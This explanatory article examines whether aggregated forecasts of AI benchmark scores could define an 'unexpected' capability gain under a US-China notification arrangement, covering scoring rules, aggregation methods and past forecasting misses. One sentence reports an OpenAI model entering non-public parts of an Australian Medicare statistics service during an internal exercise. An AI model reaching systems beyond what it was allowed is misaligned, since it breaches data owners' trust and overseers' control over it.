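# Aggregated forecasts as a neutral baseline for judging AI progress unexpected

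## What does it mean for an AI advance to be unexpected by forecasters?

An aggregated forecast combines the predictions of many people or programs into one. Forecasting platforms, tournaments and surveys of experts have all produced such forecasts about artificial intelligence, often by asking what score the best AI system will reach on a certain test by a certain date. After that date, anyone can compare the real score with the predicted one. Because the forecast records what was expected, it can serve as a baseline, and a result far enough above it can arguably be called "unexpected".

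Governments recently found a use for that word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel between their governments for AI-related incidents. Follow-up talks in Shenzhen were to create a direct alert line for serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a week beforehand. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public materials gave no definition of a reportable incident or rule for what either side should do after an alert.

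A rival government might want to hear about a dangerous AI capability when a model first acquires it, before it causes an incident. An agreement could therefore go beyond incident reporting and oblige each state to notify the other of any unexpected gain in AI capability. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai then builds a model that doubles the best score on a hard mathematics test. Beijing sends no notice, Washington protests, and Beijing replies that its engineers had seen the result coming for months. The clause would give them no way to settle who is right. The parties need a record of what people expected, and they need to agree beforehand on which record to use.

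The two governments would have to judge for themselves whether an advance was unexpected, because the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanism. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, groups the arrangements with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps that made rivals less opaque to each other. The governments may also lack the facts they need. When Washington and Moscow exchange notices under arms control treaties, each side reports on its own actions. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, objects to the nuclear analogy because advanced AI is held by private companies, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. A government that had to say whether a gain was expected would probably end up asking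 the firm that built the model.

### Whose expectation?

A third-party forecast avoids this problem. It is dated, so nobody can revise what they expected after seeing the result. It is numerical, so "well above" the forecast has a definite meaning. Both sides can read it before the result exists, and the forecasters have no model of their own to defend.

A developer's own forecast does not meet that last condition. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, providers estimate when they might develop models that surpass the highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan their response in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this rule approvingly. Developers are the obvious source of estimates for planning, but the same estimates would be close to useless as a baseline for surprise, because a company that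 wants to avoid sending notices could forecast such rapid progress that nothing it built would count as unexpected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, calls for forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Forecasters who are independent of AI laboratories do not see unreleased models, so a gain that surprises them may already be known inside the laboratory. This matters less for a notification rule, because the notice is meant to inform the government, which is also an outsider.

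One could also replace the word "unexpected" with a fixed trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a stage in which the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs and deployments that exceed agreed thresholds. Such a rule needs no forecasters. But a threshold based on a test score quickly becomes outdated, because leading benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers score AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A fixed threshold also treats a crossing that everyone expected the same as one that comes five years early, even though the other side will not have prepared for the early one.

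### What forecasters put numbers on

A baseline also needs a question whose answer is hard to dispute, and broad questions work poorly for this. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two descriptions sound similar. Forecasts about scores on named tests avoid most of this problem, and five measures come up repeatedly.

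MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains original problems by professional mathematicians, some at research level. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models cannot train on the answers.

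The METR time horizon is an estimate of how long a task can be before an AI model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases the estimate on a range of tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes

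score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit the scores already on record, 1,324 of them in the original paper, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The choice of measure affects which advances can count as unexpected. Scores on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath cannot exceed 100%, so once forecasters expect a score in the high nineties, almost no result can be far above their forecast. The index and the time horizon have no such ceiling, but the index reduces all ability to one number, a simplification that Ho and colleagues admit is false. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one. A sudden leap in a single field, such as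 virology, would raise the index only a little.

### A forecast and a result

The forecasts that matter here are probability distributions. Instead of naming one score, the forecasters spread 100% of probability over all the scores that might occur. Take an invented benchmark on which the state of the art, the best score any AI system has publicly reached, is 40% on 1 January. A forecasting platform asks what the state of the art will be on 31 December, combines the answers and publishes this:

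| Score on 31 December | Probability that the result falls below it |
|---|---|
| 48% | 10% |
| 56% | 50% |
| 64% | 80% |
| 73% | 95% |
| 76% | 97% |
| 82% | 99% |

The median of this forecast is 56%, meaning the forecasters think the result is as likely to be above that score as below it. ("Median forecast" can also mean the middle answer among many forecasters.) On 31 December the best score is 76%. Since 97% of the forecast's probability was below that score, the result is at the forecast's 97th percentile.

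Whether the best score of 76% was unexpected depends on the alarm threshold, the percentile of the forecast above which a result counts as unexpected. It was unexpected under both a 95% threshold and a rule that flags any result above the median. If the best score had been 60%, around the 65th percentile, the median rule would have flagged it but the 95% rule would not. In symbols, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecast gives to results below *x*, a rule with threshold *t* flags the result *x* whenever *F*(*x*) > *t*.

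The spread of a forecast matters as much as its median. Suppose a second, less confident group also has a median of 56% but gives a 14% chance to scores above 76%. For that group, the same result falls at the 86th percentile and triggers nothing. A result is unexpected only relative to a particular forecast, so an agreement has to name the forecast to define the word. It also has to give the forecast's date, since most people who were astonished in January would have revised their numbers by December.

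A result at the 97th percentile of a forecast could mean that something unlikely happened, since a result at least that high had only a 3% chance, or that the forecast was bad. One result isn't enough to determine which is right. A long record helps by showing whether the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. If they are, about 5% of results will exceed the 95th percentile in the long run, and about half will exceed the median. Checking this requires many resolved questions, which are questions settled by a rule stated in advance, and AI forecasting has few of them. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts first among their reasons for considering the field's infrastructure immature.

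### Above the median, in the tail, or on nobody's list

People use "unexpected" to describe at least three different situations, so if a treaty used the word without defining it, each side could choose the meaning that suited it.

In the weakest sense, an advance is unexpected if it beats the median forecast, as when people say that progress or a company's earnings "beat expectations". Half of all results beat the median of a perfectly calibrated forecast, so a notice sent on these grounds carries little information.

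An aggregated forecast can best support a definition of "unexpected" as a result in the forecast's upper tail. The forecasters considered such a result possible but gave it a small probability, which the parties can compare with a threshold they chose beforehand.

Some events are unexpected because nobody considered them, or at least nobody wrote a question about them. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. That event has no percentile in a forecast of mathematics scores. Governments may most want to hear about surprises of this kind, but a percentile rule will miss them unless somebody wrote a question about them beforehand. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the United States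 and China start by agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents, which would at least give question writers a list to start from.

### Improbable is not the same as large or dangerous

Whether an advance is unexpected depends on what forecasters predicted, not just on its size. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extended that trend to October 2028. This gives a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, compared with a few hours for the best models of 2025. A system that could do 17 weeks' work on its own would be an enormous advance, but in October 2028 it would be exactly on trend. This extrapolation is one team's, not an aggregated forecast, but the same reasoning applies to both. By contrast, on a test where scores have not moved for years and forecasters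 have become very confident in their predictions, a gain of just three percentage points can land beyond the 99th percentile of their forecast.

An advance's danger is also separate from how unexpected it is. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, grade risks by severity, from harms to particular people up to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, regardless of whether anyone predicted the harm. Al-Sayed describes the ability of American models to find and exploit software weaknesses as growing exponentially. Forecasters who noticed this trend could predict each advance, so none would pass a 95% threshold, but predicting them would not make the power grid any safer. A highly unusual result in recognising video clips might easily pass the threshold without endangering anyone.

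So a state that wants warning of danger needs some triggers that don't depend on forecasts. For governments reviewing their own plans, Sarma and colleagues suggest examples such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves or AI automating more than half of AI research. The case for also tracking surprise is that a dangerous capability does more harm when nobody has planned for it. Grey and Segerie treat unpredictability as an amplifier of other risks because safety measures lag behind capabilities that arrive earlier than expected.

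### If the forecasters are usually too low

All of this assumes that the baseline is roughly right. Grey and Segerie write that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect", and aggregated forecasts of AI benchmarks have also underpredicted progress in some well-known cases. An occasional underprediction does little damage to a notification rule. It produces a false alarm, in which the rule flags an ordinary gain because the baseline was wrong, and the parties can tolerate a few of those. Systematic underprediction across many independent questions is much worse. Ordinary progress would keep landing in the upper tail, and the 95% threshold, which should flag one result in twenty, might flag most of them. The notices would comply with the agreement, but the government receiving them would learn only that AI had improved again.

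## Who forecasts AI progress, and how are many answers made into one?

Several aggregated forecasts of AI progress exist, and they differ in who answers, how often the answers change and whether forecasters are rewarded for accuracy. They also differ in how the organisers combine the answers. The choice of method can move a forecast's 95th percentile by several points even when the individual answers stay the same.

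### Forecasts that people can revise at any time

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events in science, technology and world politics. Users propose questions, and moderators edit them until each has a stated rule that can settle it. For a numerical question, such as next December's best score on a benchmark, a forecaster builds a probability distribution from up to five overlapping curves and can change it until the question closes. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't sway the rest. By default, the combined forecast excludes predictions by bots. Most forecasters get only a public track record for their work, although tournaments pay cash prizes.

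Hypermind, a forecasting company, runs contests for prize money. In 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned a Hypermind contest on four AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Forecasters assigned probabilities to the best scores AI systems might reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

A prediction market combines forecasts through the prices at which traders buy and sell contracts, without anyone stating a probability. For example, a contract might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if the best score on some test passes 60% by December. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and such purchases push the price up. The last price is then a rough probability that gives more weight to traders who put in more money. Contracts for score thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80% would together give a probability distribution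 for the score.

Markets often price the upper tail poorly, and an alarm depends on that tail. Suppose the true chance of a very high score is 5% but the contract trades at 8 cents. To correct the price, a trader has to bet against the high score, paying 92 cents for a contract worth 95 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If the question runs for a year, the trader might do better with a government bond. Unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds, the price may well stay at 8 cents, and the apparent 95th percentile will be too high.

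### Forecasts fixed on a date

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 89 superforecasters (generalists with very good records on earlier questions) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. On numerical questions, participants gave a median and 5th and 95th percentiles, so a reader can take an alarm threshold directly from their answers, although these have not been updated since October 2022.

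AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invited people who had recently published at leading conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. Most of the questions asked when machines would reach distant milestones, such as being able to do a surgeon's job. Any payment was for taking part, so respondents had no financial reason to be accurate.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, runs a survey around the start of each year asking people to forecast where a handful of benchmarks and other indicators will be at the end of the year. Anyone can answer, so the result depends on who responds. In the 2025 edition, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The baseline could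 therefore rise if a newsletter whose readers expect human-level AI soon linked to the survey.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. At launch, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

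The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel monthly, but most months bring new questions, and it plans to repeat the recurring ones about once a year. The state of the art can also jump while a single round is open, as it did during the round reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When that round opened on 20 April, the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered after that could look up a record twice as high as the earlier one, so the day each person answered may matter when the forecasts are used as a baseline.

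### Why honest probabilities pay best

An obvious way to reward forecasters for accuracy is to pay each one, in dollars, the probability they gave to whatever happened, but this encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that some AI system will score above 60% on a test by December. An honest answer of 80% would earn an average of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = $0.68, while an answer of 100% would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = $0.80. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with the roll of a die.

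Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is the best-known example. It is a penalty, equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the same forecaster, who believes 80%, it works out like this:

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty the forecaster expects |
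|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is *q* and state *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*.

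LEAP uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also proper but penalizes misplaced certainty much more. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. For numerical questions, Metaculus uses the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result. To prevent extremely bad scores, it adds a small uniform probability to every curve, totaling about 1% across the question's range. This hardly affects a 95% alarm threshold, but a threshold at 99% or above would depend partly on the added probability.

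Organisers can also score percentiles directly. Suppose a forecaster gives *s* as their percentile at level *t*, and the result is *x*. The penalty is *t*(*x* − *s*) if the result is higher than *s* and (1 − *t*)(*s* − *x*) if it is lower. For a 75th percentile, this rule penalises a forecast that is one point too low three times as much as one that is one point too high. For a 95th percentile, it penalises the low forecast nineteen times as much. A forecaster who believes the result has a 5% chance of exceeding *s* therefore minimises their expected penalty by giving *s* as their 95th percentile.

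LEAP scores percentiles this way, but it usually asks only for the 25th, 50th and 75th. On those questions, panelists don't state a 95th percentile and can't lose money for getting it wrong. An analyst has to estimate it by fitting a curve to each person's three numbers and extrapolating well beyond the 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit such curves and warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. LEAP's medians are therefore better supported than any alarm threshold drawn from it.

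Prizes can weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. If only the top few forecasters win money, someone may expect to win more with a bold forecast that will probably fail than with an honest one that guarantees a place in the middle. Metaculus instead divides the prize pool among everyone with a positive total score, in proportion to the square of that score. It considers this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Even imperfect incentives seem better than none. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people forecast more accurately under proper scoring rules than when they had nothing at stake.

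### Two forecasters, two alarm thresholds

Someone then has to combine the forecasters' answers into one distribution. Suppose Anna and Bruno are forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Anna's median is 50%, her 90th percentile is 56% and her 95th is 58%. Bruno's forecast has the same bell shape but is 20 percentage points higher, so his median is 70%, his 90th percentile is 76% and his 95th is 78%.

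One method is to average their percentiles. The combined median is then 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%, and the combined 95th percentile is 68%, halfway between 58% and 78%.

The other method is to take each possible score and average the probabilities that Anna and Bruno give to a lower result. Anna is practically certain that the result will be below 76% and Bruno is 90% sure, so the average is 95%. The combined 95th percentile is therefore 76%. The combined median is still 60%.

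The result is 72%. Both methods use the same forecasts and give the same combined median. But averaging percentiles puts the result above the 99th percentile, which triggers the alarm, while averaging probabilities puts it around the 83rd, which does not.

With a third forecaster, Clara, another way to combine the answers is to take the median, or middle answer. If Clara gives the same forecast as Anna, the median is Anna's curve at every point, and Bruno's forecast has no effect on the result.

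| Method | 95th percentile, Anna and Bruno | 95th percentile, with Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Average the percentiles | 68% | 65% |
| Average the probabilities | 76% | 75% |
| Take the median | no middle answer | 58% |

With the median, a result of 62% would trigger a notice, although Bruno had thought a score that low very unlikely.

The best method depends on why Anna and Bruno disagree. If both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, their errors partly cancel, and it makes sense to average the percentiles. But Bruno may know of a new training method that Anna hasn't heard of, and nobody can tell yet whether it will work. In that case the outcome may match one of their forecasts but will almost certainly not fall halfway between them, so it makes more sense to average the probabilities, which gives weight to both possibilities.

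LEAP's experts forecast the share of American work hours in 2030 in which people will use generative AI, and the resulting range depends on how their answers are combined. When Murphy and colleagues took the median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles, the range was 9% to 28%. Averaging the experts' probabilities gave a range of 7.3% to 34.6%. A baseline built from median percentiles leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, that disagreement made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

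The argument for averaging probabilities isn't decisive. Murphy and colleagues point out that if every forecaster is well calibrated, the average of their probability distributions is too wide, so fewer than 5% of results would exceed its 95th percentile. If the individual forecasters are overconfident, as people often are, the extra width could help. Murphy and colleagues also note that a simple median performs well in many settings, but a method can be accurate overall and still put the 95th percentile in the wrong place.

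### Giving some people more weight

A combined forecast can also give some answers more weight than others. Metaculus's main forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that favours recent predictions. Standing predictions are numbered from 1, starting with the oldest, and the weight of number *n* is proportional to *e*<sup>√*n*</sup>. On a question with 100 forecasters, about the newest twelve predictions carry half the weight. This lets the forecast react quickly to news even if most people never return to the page, but it also lets a dozen people move the baseline shortly before the parties record it.

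Forecasts can also be weighted by each forecaster's record. For years Metaculus published a second forecast that gave more weight to people who had done well before, then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. This forecast was slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with an average Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports scores of 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions, and suggests the difference may be larger on AI questions. Metaculus retired the second forecast in November 2024. A median is probably still the better choice for a baseline that rival governments have to trust, since either side can reproduce it with a spreadsheet.

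### How much the choice moved a real survey

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Each respondent had given three points on a probability curve, for instance the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The original analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the probabilities year by year. They found a 20% chance by 2031, and an 80% chance by 2110, of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2051 and 2843.

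Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. He merged the two questions, giving them equal weight, because he regarded them as two descriptions of the same event. He used curves flexible enough to pass through all three of a person's points, and he took the median instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If the machines arrived in 2040, a rule that flagged the earliest fifth of outcomes would flag their arrival under his forecast but not under the original forecast for tasks.

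The new curves barely changed the combined result, even though some of the old ones had fitted badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Using the median instead of the mean made a much bigger difference. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median gave lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later, which made the forecast look more confident. On the automation of all occupations, a large majority gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones that pulled up the mean. Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low".

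Some methods of combining answers failed. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people had entered enormous numbers.

Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme opinions. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the first forecaster switches to 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. That seems attractive for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% is large. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole result zero, and so many respondents had given 0% or 100% that Adamczewski couldn't use the method.

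### The question people thought they were answering

Combining answers cannot repair a badly worded question. AI Impacts asked half its survey respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year at which a given probability would be reached. The two wordings should lead to the same forecast, but they produced different ones. On the automation of retail sales jobs, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the second group gave an earlier year for a 50% chance.

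In a question about the general pace of AI progress, LEAP's first release presented a predicted vote share as a probability. Panelists read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can surpass the best human minds. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario when the institute polled them in December 2030. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario, but the 23% was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose it.

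The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ widely from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate (a 0% chance of rapid progress), but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 25%. Another expert might think rapid progress is 20% likely, and that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, while 10% would call progress rapid even if it wasn't. Their expected vote share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The two answers are almost the same, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the experts disagree.

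After outside critics pointed out the error, the institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction couldn't fix the data, because some panelists had probably misread the question in the same way, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute had chosen the strange wording because it sensibly wanted a question it could score. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but a poll of the panel will produce a definite number. In the spring of 2026 the institute tried a clearer version, asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This question also has a definite outcome, and its answer is a probability rather than an expected share of panelists.

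The scenario labels were also misleading. Murphy and colleagues summarised slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", but the description panelists read included household robots that could load dishwashers and AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected less than this by 2030 still had to count that outcome as "slow".

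Benchmark questions are easier to word, but they still need detailed rules. LEAP's question about FrontierMath covers only the three lower tiers of difficulty, relies on scores reported by Epoch AI, names a panel of outside experts as a fallback, and allows for an adjustment if a model has trained on the problems. Even "the best score" needs a definition. Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey guessed too high on one benchmark, where Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved at some point by at least one model, more than any single model had solved. A forecast of 85% would have been too high if "the best score" meant the best result by a single model, but too low if it meant the share of problems solved by any model.

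## How far off were the forecasts made before 2023?

Analysts have scored three large sets of AI forecasts from before 2023: Jacob Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and a Metaculus tournament commissioned in 2019 by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in all three underestimated progress on benchmarks. They also overestimated progress in some other areas, such as making image classifiers harder to fool and cutting the price of green hydrogen.

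### From 7% to 50% on MATH

When Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH. The researchers who built the benchmark had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond AI.

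Hypermind's forecasters were bolder, expecting 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who began to expect faster progress. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a very good general forecasting record, thought the crowd was too optimistic about both MATH and MMLU and submitted lower numbers.

On MMLU, the best score at the time was 49.8%. The contest's other two benchmarks tested computer vision. One asks models to recognise what is happening in short video clips. The other measures adversarial robustness, meaning how often an image classifier still gives the right answer after an attacker has slightly altered the picture to fool it. The forecasts and results for 30 June 2022 were:

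| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH score was almost as high as the one forecasters had expected for three years later. Steinhardt (2023) recalled in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that performance had landed "in the far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions. Scores on both MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, which should contain nine results out of ten.

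A calibrated forecast leaves a 5% chance that the result lands above such an interval. If the four benchmarks were independent, two or more results would land above their intervals only about 1.4% of the time. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because a better language model tends to raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. Still, bad luck does not explain very well why a result was 50.3% when the forecast was 12.7%.

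The vision results were less extreme. Video recognition accuracy was about two points above the forecast and robustness was about four points below it, but forecasters had given both outcomes some probability. Steinhardt found the combination worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safety.

### Was the contest to blame?

Weak financial incentives may partly explain the forecasters' errors. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, so the average forecaster could expect about $20 for each yearly question. Many of them may also have had more practice with geopolitics than with machine learning.

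A more serious problem was that Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability on some questions. Someone who privately gave a 10% chance to a very high score might have had to enter a curve that gave it almost none, so progress could look unexpected even if the forecasters' beliefs were sensible.

Lifland had complained about the limit, but he hadn't reached it on the 2022 MATH question. He said he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he thought it 90% likely that the result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and thought it might also have brought it inside the crowd's interval. So the interface may well have caused the MMLU miss, but it cannot explain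 much of the MATH miss.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Their software didn't limit the spread of their answers. They gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the score AI had already reached in 2022.

This check was not fully independent, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022), he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on both language benchmarks. He still finished 70th out of 146 in the contest, slightly better than average.

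Timing also affected the miss. Google published its Minerva model's record result on MATH on the day the question was settled. Had the paper appeared a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Because the baseline had only one deadline a year, the miss would instead have appeared in the next year's round, for which the original forecasters had expected 21%.

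### A better year for some forecasters

After Minerva, people made new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's research group spent a meeting on forecasting, and he published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Metaculus had opened a parallel question on MATH two weeks earlier, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to submit forecasts.

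By the deadline, the best score on MATH was 69.6% and the best on MMLU was 86.4%. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The Metaculus forecast from the same day was only a little higher than Steinhardt's, and he judged it slightly better than his own.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where the result fell inside their fairly narrow distribution. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution for the second year in a row. When their MMLU median stood at 72.5% in July 2022, Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters then had another month to revise their forecast.

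Metaculus and Steinhardt were clearly the most accurate in this experiment. Sarma and colleagues describe them as the best calibrated, but two results provide very little evidence about calibration. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contained only 70% of results would still capture both about half the time. The two results were also related, since GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the MATH record. Steinhardt noted how small the sample was.

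The date of a forecast can matter as much as who made it. A reader of *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gave the Metaculus median for MMLU as 83%, which was 3.4 points below the result of 86.4%. But on the page for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the forecast beside that result has a median of 86.6%, with half its probability between 85.6% and 87.9%. OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March 2023, so forecasters had probably seen it by the time of this later forecast. If a treaty used the later forecast as its baseline, it would be comparing the result with a number that probably already reflected it.

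One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, commenting on Steinhardt's assessment, said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. An honest answer from them might have improved the crowd's forecast, but it would have used information that someone had trusted them to keep secret.

Readers also disagreed about what counted as a result. Soon after the round ended, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the official record. Some readers wanted to count it, but others replied that many of the competitions the problems come from ban calculators, and that a short program can solve some problems by trying every possible answer. Two governments could disagree in the same way over a result that determines whether an alarm is raised.

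### The last two rounds

Steinhardt does not appear to have published an assessment of the contest's 2024 and 2025 rounds. The Metaculus follow-up question on MATH closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved after its scheduled resolution date two months later. Such delays would be inconvenient if a notification rule depended on how questions resolved.

Hypermind's original forecast for the best MATH score by June 2025 had a median of 52% and a range of roughly 40% to 60%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best score before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The record could not have fallen by June, so Hypermind's median was more than 40 percentage points too low. In 2021, Steinhardt had thought 52% was wildly ambitious.

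The final community forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, by which time forecasters could look up the score.

### Superforecasters and experts

The XPT took place just as Minerva's results were changing expectations. Participants gave their first forecasts around July 2022 and their final ones around October. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. By the autumn, they had raised their forecast considerably. One participant cited Steinhardt's 2022 results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

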